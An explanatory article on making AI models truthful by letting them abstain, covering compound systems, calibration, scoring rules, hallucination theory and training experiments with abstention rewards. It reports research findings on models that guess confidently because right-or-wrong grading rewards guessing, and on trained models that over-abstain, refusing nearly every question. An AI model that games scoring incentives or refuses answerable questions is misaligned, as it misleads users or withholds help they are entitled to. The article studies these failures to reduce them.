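# Building truthful AI assistants that can abstain: how generators, critics, retrieval and calibration share the guarantees

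## What a compound assistant is, and what truthful, abstaining and guaranteed mean

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Nearly all current assistants are built around a large language model, a statistical model that developers first train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word and then train further to give useful replies. These models answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" and got three different answers, one of them the name of an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none of the assistants said it did not know or asked for more context.

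Developers can train a model to reply "I don't know" more often when its answer would be wrong. They can also add parts outside the model that fetch evidence, check the proposed answer and decide whether the user sees it. In both cases, developers want to promise that released answers are rarely wrong, but it is often hard to tell which component makes that promise true.

### One question through the system

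*Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), gives the example question "How many stamps were produced in the USSR in 1938?" In a simple compound assistant, a retriever searches a document collection and returns Wikipedia's page on the postage stamps of the USSR. The generator, the language model that proposes answers, receives the question and the page and outputs a specific figure. A critic, which is a learned and fallible model, then receives the question, the page and the figure, and judges whether the page supports the figure. A scoring step converts that judgement into an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the figure is right. Finally, the abstention gate compares the estimate with a threshold and either releases the figure or replaces it with "I don't know".

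The survey lists this question and page as an example of insufficient context, so a good critic gives the figure a low score and the gate withholds it. If the critic scores the figure too high, the user gets an invented number that a real Wikipedia page appears to support.

Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the name "compound AI system" to a 2024 post by Matei Zaharia and co-authors from Berkeley's AI research group. Zaharia also co-wrote *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which restates the definition that a compound system addresses AI tasks by combining several interacting components. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) contrasts this with a single statistical model that predicts the next token, and notes that "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" often mean the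 same thing. Under the definition that Chen, Ye and Wang adopt, fine-tuning alone does not create a compound system because it changes the model without connecting it to other components, so a model trained to abstain is still a single model.

A more recent account, *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), sorts the parts into models, algorithms and tools, joined by explicit control logic. In the stamp example, the generator and the critic are models, the search index is a tool, and the gate is an algorithm. The gate is the only part whose behaviour is easy to verify, because it is ordinary code that compares a number with a threshold, though the number itself may be unreliable.

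### Four ways in which parts can be separate

Several parts of a compound assistant may use the same model, even if a diagram shows them as separate boxes. Two parts can differ in their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), context (the text each call receives), information (the outside evidence each can draw on) and training objective (what training rewarded). The errors one part could catch in another depend on these differences.

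When a system prompts one model twice, the two calls are separate only in context. Kalai and colleagues tested such a system on 4,326 factual questions with four frontier models. Each model produced two independent responses and then judged whether they were consistent. The system released the first response if they were and abstained if they were not. This reduced both wrong and right answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that this kind of check can miss systematic errors, because they can be perfectly consistent. If training has left a model with the wrong date for a battle, it may well give that date both times.

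Terven and colleagues built a system with a different kind of separation. They froze one model, Qwen3-14B, as the generator and trained a small set of extra weights on the same base model to predict whether a candidate answer was correct. The resulting selector has its own training objective and a few weights of its own, but it receives only the question and the candidate answer, so it has no information that the generator lacks. It would have such information if it also received a retrieved page that the generator did not.

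Using models with separate weights can help when they fail at different things. Chen, Davis and colleagues show this on 100 synthetic questions. Each question came with a table of 200 small arithmetic tasks, and the system had to pick the right one and solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always picked the right task but had trouble telling whether 10.9 exceeds 10.11, while Gemini 1.5 Pro handled the arithmetic but picked the wrong task. The system answered every question correctly when each model did the step it was good at. Both models are old and the task is artificial, so the result mainly shows that such complementary pairs exist.

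*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), at the other end, uses a single prompt containing a request for a stated confidence, the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and some principles about truthfulness. The model answers or abstains in a single pass, and no part of the system is separate in any of the four senses.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system honest if it asserts nothing that it does not believe, and truthful if it mostly succeeds in avoiding false statements. Testing truthfulness means comparing a system's statements with the world, while testing honesty means comparing them with the system's beliefs, which requires some account of what an AI system's beliefs are. An honest system whose beliefs are all true is also truthful, but one with false beliefs will state falsehoods while remaining honest. Evans and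 colleagues worry that training could produce such false beliefs, because a system rewarded both for honesty and for stating a convenient falsehood has an incentive to believe it.

They recommend truthfulness as the standard to enforce, partly for a reason that applies directly to compound systems. Suppose a company's spokesperson says something that she believes but that other staff know to be false. She has not lied, though we might say that the company has. The same problem can arise in an assistant made of many parts. If the generator's internal state favours one figure for the Soviet stamps and the critic's favours another, it is unclear which component's belief the released answer should match. But anyone with the right records can check whether the answer is true.

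Truthfulness is hard to judge because nobody has full knowledge of what is true. Evans and colleagues therefore aim their standard at "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. Experiments face the same difficulty because they count an answer as right when it agrees with a reference answer. Terven and colleagues note that exact matching can reject a valid answer that is missing from the reference list.

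Truthfulness, in the narrow sense that Evans and colleagues use, almost never requires a system to say anything, so abstaining is a legitimate way to be truthful.

### Reasons to abstain

Wen and colleagues define abstention as the refusal to answer a query. Some refusals protect safety or privacy and have little to do with truth. The simplest reason for the others is missing knowledge. Wen and colleagues give the example of a question about the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a person about whom a model may have learned very little. In an extreme case, such as a question about the fastest form of transport in 2050, nobody has the knowledge. Evidence can also be missing when someone knows the fact, as with the stamps, and retrieved evidence can conflict with itself or with what the model learned in training.

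Other questions have something wrong with them. "What causes the symptoms?" is incomplete, and a question about who sings a certain song is ambiguous if several artists recorded it. A question may also rest on a false premise, such as one that asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, since he won only one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain in situations that include false premises, underspecified questions and outdated information.

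A confidence threshold handles missing knowledge much better than it handles a defective question. When a question is ambiguous, a generator can be nearly certain of its answer to one reading while the user meant the other. Wen and colleagues therefore describe the decision with separate functions for whether the query can be answered and how confident the model is in its response, and a zero on either is enough for full abstention. The best reply to a defective question is often a request to restate it. Kalai and colleagues count a request for more context as abstaining, which makes sense because the assistant has withheld an answer. Wen and colleagues don't count replies that ignore or reframe the question, which is consistent with this because an assistant that quietly answers a different question has withheld nothing. Abstention can also be partial, as when an assistant gives the year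 of an event but declines to give the day.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Suppose an assistant proposes an answer and a confidence for each of 100 questions, and someone grades all the answers, including those the gate withheld.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong | Gate at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 2 | released |
| 0.80 | 20 | 16 | 4 | released |
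| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 8 | withheld |
| 0.30 | 20 | 6 | 14 | withheld |
| All | 100 | 72 | 28 | 60 released |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 60 in 100, or 60%. Selective risk is the share of released answers that are wrong, here 6 in 60, or 10%. Without the gate, coverage would be 100% and selective risk 28%. Selective risk is easy to confuse with the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, here 6 in 100, or 6%. Terven and colleagues point out the difference because some methods bound the smaller quantity, and a user who reads "at most 6% errors" may think it refers to the released answers.

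Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint on the same theory as the paper by Kalai and colleagues, describes the strict version that A. P. Dawid proposed in 1982. It should rain on about a fraction t of the days for which the forecaster gives a probability t of rain. Every row of the table meets this test, since 38 of 40 is 95%, 16 of 20 is 80%, and so on.

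For a gate to be useful, its confidence scores must rank right answers above wrong ones as well as be calibrated. An assistant that gave each of the 100 answers a confidence of 0.72 would be perfectly calibrated, but the gate could not use those identical scores to separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

### When answering pays

Why put the threshold at 0.75? The answer depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1−t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

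p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, and the left side simplifies to p − t. So answering is better exactly when p > t.

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives 2, which is an error; Kalai and colleagues give 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 and is worth giving, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2 and is not. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Most tests of language models still work this way, which is a large part of why models guess.

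Applied to the table, the rule gives 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones, for a score of 54 − 18 = 36. Releasing all 100 answers gives 72 − 84 = −12. Releasing the 0.60 row as well as the top two gives 66 − 42 = 24. The selective risk is then 17.5%, below the 25% that the threshold allows, but only because the average includes the two better rows. The 20 answers in the 0.60 row lose points on their own. The rule doesn't supply p, so if the assistant were overconfident and labelled that row 0.80, the gate would let it through and the same loss would follow.

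### Guarantees and scores

A guarantee is a stated bound on error, together with the assumptions under which it holds. Some guarantees follow from a system's design and don't require testing on sampled questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator. It answers stored questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums, such as 3+8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database entries are correct and the calculator works, no answer it gives is wrong. But its coverage of the questions people actually ask is close to nil.

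Statistical guarantees are computed from sample data. In the table, 6 of 60 released answers were wrong, but a system with a somewhat higher true risk could easily have produced the same result by chance. If the developer fixed the threshold before looking at these questions, and if the questions are independent draws from the stream that users will send, a standard binomial calculation bounds the true selective risk at about 19% with 95% confidence, nearly double the observed rate. A larger sample would bring the two figures closer together. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for computing such bounds, relies on the weaker assumption of exchangeability, which means that reordering the new and calibration questions would not change their joint distribution. Either assumption fails if users start asking about things that the sample did not contain.

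A benchmark score records what a system did on one set of questions. It provides no bound for any other set, and little of the result may carry over. On 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selector of Terven and colleagues raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a filter that used the original model's own calibrated confidence. The researchers then tested the selector, without refitting it, on 500 questions from another collection, NQ-Open. It still beat the filter, but under a rule equivalent to the one above, it scored lower than a system that always abstains.

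An error bound means little unless we also know the system's coverage, because a system that always abstains is never wrong. It automatically satisfies any cap on the share of questions that receive a wrong answer. Evans and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a system with no beliefs and no statements is trivially both honest and truthful. A system that always abstains has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because there are no released answers to divide by.

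In practice, systems can come close to abstaining on every question. Zong and colleagues prompted Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, and its coverage on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, fell to 0.2%. The same prompt reduced GPT-5 mini's coverage from 97% to 29% and its selective risk from 53% to 22%. To check whether GPT-5 mini had abstained on the right questions, the researchers made it give its best guess on each of them. The prompt had blocked 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but had let through only 47% of those that would have been right. The gate in the table blocks 22 of 28 wrong answers (79%) and lets through 54 of 72 right ones (75%).

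## The generator: what one model can do alone

Supporters of compound systems often argue that a single model cannot certify its own answers. A generator learns to produce likely text, which is sometimes false, and it has only partial information about its own reliability. They conclude that an assistant guaranteed to make few errors needs other parts to check the generator.

Terven and colleagues measured that partial access. They showed Qwen3-14B its own candidate answers, asked whether each was correct, and scored each answer by how strongly the model favoured "True" over "False". A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time on TriviaQA and 65% on NQ-Open, compared with 50% by chance.

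That is too little to certify an answer, but a model that abstained on exactly the questions it would get wrong would be truthful even if nobody could prove it. An outside examiner with an answer key can also provide the proof by grading a sample of the model's answers and computing a bound on its error rate, just as for a larger system. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5 on SimpleQA, the 4,326 factual questions used in their consistency test, and about 47% of the answers it gave were wrong. If users' questions were independent draws from the same source, a binomial calculation would put the true selective risk below 50% with 95% confidence. Few people would want that guarantee, but it is valid and requires no critic or retriever.

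A bound on a model's error rate applies to the average over many questions. To support a particular answer, you have to compare it with a document, a proof or some other evidence. The case for adding components such as critics or retrieval is therefore strong when individual answers need support, but weak when a bound on the average is enough. How low a single model's error can go depends on its training.

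### Why predicting text leads to errors

Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the collection contains no falsehoods. Their main result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the bars count the members of a set.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | the valid texts, including "I don't know" |
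| E | the plausible texts that contain an error |
| p | the distribution of training texts, which gives E no probability |
| p̂ | the distribution from which the pretrained model samples |
| err | the probability that a text sampled from p̂ is in E |
| err_iiv | the model's error rate on an "is it valid?" test |
| δ | the gap between p̂ and p in the total probability of texts above the test's threshold |

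Half of the texts in the "is it valid?" test come from p and count as valid. The other half are random draws from E and count as errors. The model classifies each text x without extra training, accepting it if p̂(x) is above the threshold 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. A false text above the threshold is a mistake on the test, where it has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The model produces that text with a probability above 1/|E|, so the mistake counts at least twice as much in err as it does on the test. Valid texts below the threshold are also mistakes on the test, and the model gives all of them together a probability of at most |V|/|E|. But if δ is small, the model must produce texts from below the threshold about as often as they appear in the training data, so most of the probability it gives to texts below the threshold has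 to fall on false ones.

For example, suppose the training distribution always gives a person's correct birthday, but the model has seen nothing about the people in question. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and the version of the theorem for questions uses these per-question counts. A model that picks one of the 365 dates at random gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is zero because nothing lies above the threshold. The lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the actual error rate is 99.7%.

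A model that always replies "I don't know" also rejects every date, so err_iiv is again 1/2. But all of its output lies above the threshold and none of the training text does, so δ is 1. The bound is therefore negative, which is consistent with the model's actual error rate of zero.

Pretraining pushes models away from this second solution. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to keep the total at 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the training loss at s = 1 has size δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, and training will find that improvement if the model is flexible enough. They call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This kind of calibration concerns how likely a model is to produce each text, so a model can have a large δ and still state accurate confidence in its answers.

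### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, the theory gives an error rate that can in principle be estimated from the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. It builds on Alan Turing's estimator, in which the share of a sample made up of items seen once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be new.

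With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms matter for smaller collections. With δ = 0 and 100 million examples, the bound is about 18%, but with one million it is only about 8%.

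The proof relies on training revealing nothing about an arbitrary fact that the data omits. We can therefore treat the right answer as if it were picked at random after training, so no training method can do better than chance on it.

The training data also contains examples of "I don't know", but these don't help because they reflect what the writers knew, not what the model has learned. The author of an obituary knows the birthday and states it, so a model that imitates obituaries will state one too. The supplement by Kalai and colleagues describes a calibrated model that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every answer in the data. On a question it has not seen answered, it abstains as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise guesses at random.

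The result applies to a simplified world in which each fact has one wording and training questions come from the same distribution as later ones. It also covers only one cause of error. The bound is close to zero for country capitals, which appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, and models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

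### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. Later training can raise δ, and the theorem then allows an error rate of zero. The preprint's proof that a system need not hallucinate is the question-and-answer database with a calculator, a system that abstains on everything else.

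The example refutes the claim that all useful systems must hallucinate. It is weaker evidence about language models because it has no learned generator. The theorem allows for a single network that behaves as well as the example, but it doesn't show that any training method will produce one.

According to OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a single model can abstain when it is uncertain. OpenAI adds that this may be easier for a small model, because one that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned some must judge how far to trust its answer. But this argument assumes that the model can detect its uncertainty, and Qwen3-14B's True/False scores show how incomplete that ability can be.

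### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers use later training stages to reduce hallucination, and error rates have fallen. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's scoring methods work against this effort. Right-or-wrong grading scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention. However uncertain the model is, at least one answer has some chance of earning the point, so abstaining is never the best choice.

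"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6.

A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA shows the effect. (Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.) The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead in accuracy had come from guessing more often.

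The four frontier models in the consistency test answered the same questions in February 2026, with default settings and no retrieval step added by the researchers. The percentages of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the models' published scores, so each may be off by about a percentage point. The last two columns show the results with the consistency check applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective risk | Coverage with check | Selective risk with check |
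|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, so these rates are probably worse than a typical user would see. All four developers have since released newer models, but the differences in behaviour are still informative. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the four but gave nearly as few wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro, because it declined to answer a third of the questions.

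Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can adjust. This helped at a penalty of one point: GPT-5's mean score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, even though the prompt stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

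### Rewards with three outcomes

One remedy is to reward abstaining during training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" an adjustable reward r. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2.

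They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, and added "I don't know" as a fifth. At r = −0.5 the break-even point is 25%, which a random guess among four options reaches, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3 the break-even point is 65%, and the smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question. Before training, Qwen-3-4B got 65% right and 27% wrong with the same option to abstain. After training at r = 0.3, it got 48% right and 10% wrong and abstained on 41%. Its selective risk fell from about 29% to 18%, but the test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

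The method failed on mathematics problems without answer options. Before training, Granite abstained on them only 0.03% of the time. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the sampled responses, and after training the model never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning, replacing a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". After both stages, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%.

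Jha and colleagues count this as a success because the untrained model had been wrong 54% of the time. But 26 wrong answers out of 61 is a selective risk of 43%, and the model trained only with reinforcement learning, which never abstained, was wrong 34% of the time. The preliminary stage had taught the model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. A variant trained to say "I don't know" to the questions the original model had missed did even worse, with a selective risk of 61%. Jha and colleagues think too many of its training examples, about 60%, were abstentions.

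### Training a stated confidence

A fixed reward trains a model to one level of caution, but different uses call for different levels. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow a threshold in the prompt. For each mathematics problem, they drew a random threshold t, told the model its value, and deducted t/(1−t) points for an error. The refusal rate barely changed with t, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where refusing can never help.

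They then took the threshold out of the prompt and trained the model to state a confidence p with each answer. A simple rule releases the answer if p is at least t. To train for all thresholds at once, they gave a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, and averaged the result over t from 0 to 1. Let v be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rule releases the answer for thresholds up to p, which contributes (2v − 1)p. It withholds the answer for higher thresholds, which contributes the integral of 2t − 1 from p to 1, or p − p². The total reward is

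2pv − p².

If the model reports confidence p and its true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when it reports its true chance (p = q). The expected reward is then q², so being right more often also raises it.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. They also tested it on SimpleQA without further training. In the table, "ranking" is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and "calibration error" measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

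| Confidence score | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Ranking | Calibration error | SimpleQA: accuracy | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Trained stated confidence | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 6% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Value network | 39% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, stated confidence | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 44% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

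On mathematics, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, although GPT-5 solved many more problems. Its training did not lower its accuracy relative to ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, which reached 36%.

Wu and colleagues conclude from SimpleQA that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. The ranking of answers by confidence improved, but the confidence itself remained far too high. At a threshold of 0.5, the decision to answer or abstain was correct on 54% of questions. Always abstaining would have been correct on 94%, because the model knew only 6% of the answers. It follows that the model gave wrong answers to at least 40% of all questions, and that nearly nine in ten of its released answers were wrong.

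### Evidence of a decision inside the model

These experiments also bear on whether a model has a mechanism that decides between answering and abstaining. The value network in the table is a second network that the training algorithm uses to predict each response's reward. It gave the best-calibrated confidence on BeyondAIME, so a response evidently contains a lot of information about whether it will succeed.

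But when Wu and colleagues read the value network's prediction word by word, it dropped when a solution reached a contradiction, not at the earlier step where the solution went wrong. It rose when the solution verified a result. The network was estimating how the attempt would end, which helps in deciding whether to release a finished answer but doesn't locate the faulty claim.

Models seem less able to use such a signal to decide whether to answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to report a useful confidence but did not learn to apply a stated threshold. The frontier models did better. Kalai and colleagues report that raising the stated threshold led to more abstention in all cases but one. The models still answered too often at the strict thresholds. This behavioural evidence is consistent with several internal mechanisms.

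### Separating exploration from commitment

Withholding a long answer because one claim is doubtful wastes the other claims. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a model to explore freely in its reasoning, label how reliable each step is, and build the final answer mainly from the reliable steps.

They made the training examples in three stages. First, a model wrote its reasoning and an answer. Then a checking tool called VeriScore split each reasoning step into small claims, looked for evidence with a search engine, and computed the share of claims that the evidence supported. Steps with a low share received an "unreliable" label. Finally, GPT-5 rewrote the answer to remove or soften whatever depended on those steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. The researchers then trained the original model to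 produce the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer in one pass.

Across five benchmarks of long answers, this raised the mean score of Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 73.1 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 71.8. Baselines trained to abstain from whole answers scored 44.2 and 24.2. The score combines the share of supported claims with their number, so it heavily penalises an assistant that says nothing. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to create the training labels and grade the results, which may favour their method.

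At run time this model works alone, without outside evidence. During training it learned from a search engine, a checking tool and a stronger model. These improved its judgement about the kinds of claims they had checked, but they aren't available at run time to check new ones.

### Training the generator or adding a selector

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain on factual questions without retrieval. The first trains the generator by reinforcement learning, and the second freezes the generator and trains the selector. With τ as the threshold, their scoring rule gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", which is the earlier release rule on a different scale. They tested at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning.

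The experiment used four versions of reinforcement learning, each run with three random seeds. Every run used 504 TriviaQA questions and 12,096 sampled responses. The versions differed in how many responses the algorithm compared at a time, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the penalty for an error followed the stated threshold or stayed at 0.75. For the selector, the frozen model produced four candidate answers to each of 2,000 questions, which gave 8,000 examples labelled right or wrong. The baseline filter used the original model's True/False score, calibrated on 500 other questions.

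The table averages over the two thresholds and the seeds. It includes the version of reinforcement learning that scored highest on both question sets.

| Method | TriviaQA: mean score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: mean score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
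| Calibrated filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% | undefined |

On TriviaQA, the selector beat the filter with all three seeds, by an average of 0.018 points per question (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026). At a threshold of 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of questions, but the selector cut selective risk from 23.0% to 16.2%. At 0.85, the filter released only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 20.9% of questions with a selective risk of 11.3%. Most of the rise in average coverage comes from this higher threshold.

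The selector did better because it learned to rank the answers more accurately. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the original True/False score. Better labels alone don't explain the gain, because the results hardly changed when the researchers used the same 8,000 labels to readjust the original score. That adjustment left the order of the answers as it was.

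The comparisons among the four versions of reinforcement learning were inconclusive. Making the penalty for an error depend on the stated threshold raised the mean score by 0.036, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the score fell for one of the three seeds. The intervals for the other two changes also included zero. The algorithm may be part of the reason, because it compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. If every response in the group is an answer, a higher τ lowers all their rewards equally, so the comparison stays the same. The model therefore learns how much answering lowers its reward only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. Jha and colleagues had a more extreme form of this problem when their model never abstained on mathematics.

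On NQ-Open, the selector again ranked answers better than the original score did. But at the 0.65 threshold, 45.7% of its released answers were wrong, above the rule's 35% limit. The calibration was done on TriviaQA and was too optimistic for the new questions.

Grading errors account for some of this shortfall. The researchers reviewed 150 responses and found 40 that exact matching had wrongly marked as errors. Correcting those labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA but raised its mean score on NQ-Open to −0.004. The interval for that score included zero, so it is unclear whether the selector was better or worse than always abstaining there. One person made the final judgements, starting from labels that ChatGPT had proposed.

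The study supports adding a selector in this setting, but the comparison was uneven. The selector learned from about four times as many questions as each reinforcement-learning run, although it needed much less computing time. The experiments cover only one model family and short English questions, and a different reinforcement-learning recipe might do better. Every question has a reference answer, so the study tests only whether a model abstains when it lacks knowledge. A selector trained to predict whether an answer is right may not recognise the false premises and underspecified questions in AbstentionBench.

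The selector adapts the generator's own weights and uses no outside evidence, so its success suggests that Qwen3-14B already contained information about which answers were wrong, even though the model's True/False score did not reflect it. Separate training and a separate release decision made that information usable, but did not add facts that were missing from the original weights.

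## The abstention gate: scoring confidence and setting a threshold

An abstention gate computes a score for the proposed answer, turns the score into a probability or a ranking, and compares the result with a threshold. A developer can make a valid guarantee about errors with almost any score, because the guarantee depends on how the developer sets the threshold. But if the score separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, the gate must withhold many right answers to stop the wrong ones.

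### Scores from the model's own probabilities

The score that takes the least computation is the probability the generator gave its answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's successive words or word fragments. Developers usually work with the logarithm of this product, called the log-probability. Each added word lowers the score, so a long correct answer can score below a short wrong one.

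The True/False score that Terven and colleagues used as their baseline, usually called P(True), reduces this problem.

Some commercial services don't provide these probabilities, but a developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Zong and colleagues compared a threshold on stated confidence with their I-CALM prompt, which leaves the model to decide whether to answer. With GPT-5 mini on PopQA, both methods answered 56% of questions. Selective risk was 32% with the threshold and 36% with the prompt, but the prompt did better with the other two models tested.

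### Agreement among repeated answers

A system can also sample several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and co-authors introduced in 2023, groups the samples by meaning, so that "1912" and "in the year 1912" count as one answer. If group k contains a share p_k of the samples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

If seven of ten samples give 1912, two give 1913 and one gives 1921, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed, so the gate releases answers when the entropy is low.

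*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) points out that entropy describes the whole spread of answers and doesn't score any particular one. Its system instead takes the model's most likely answer, samples ten more, and asks the model how similar each one is to the first. The score is the number of samples that match. The comparison prompt includes the question because two different answers can both be right. If someone asks for a European capital, "London" and "Paris" are equally good, but comparing meanings alone would treat them as disagreement.

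Like the consistency check in the first section, these scores miss errors that the model repeats. If all ten samples give the same wrong date, the entropy is 0 and the match count is perfect. Any agreement threshold that blocks this answer also blocks every correct answer that the model repeats as consistently. P(True) and stated confidence have a similar weakness because they come from the same weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) notes that confident hallucinations receive low uncertainty scores in general.

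### Learned probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses the generator's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to predict whether that answer is right. Developers train it on graded answers. It can catch some consistent errors if they leave a recognisable trace in the hidden states, but, like the learned selector, it adds no facts about the world.

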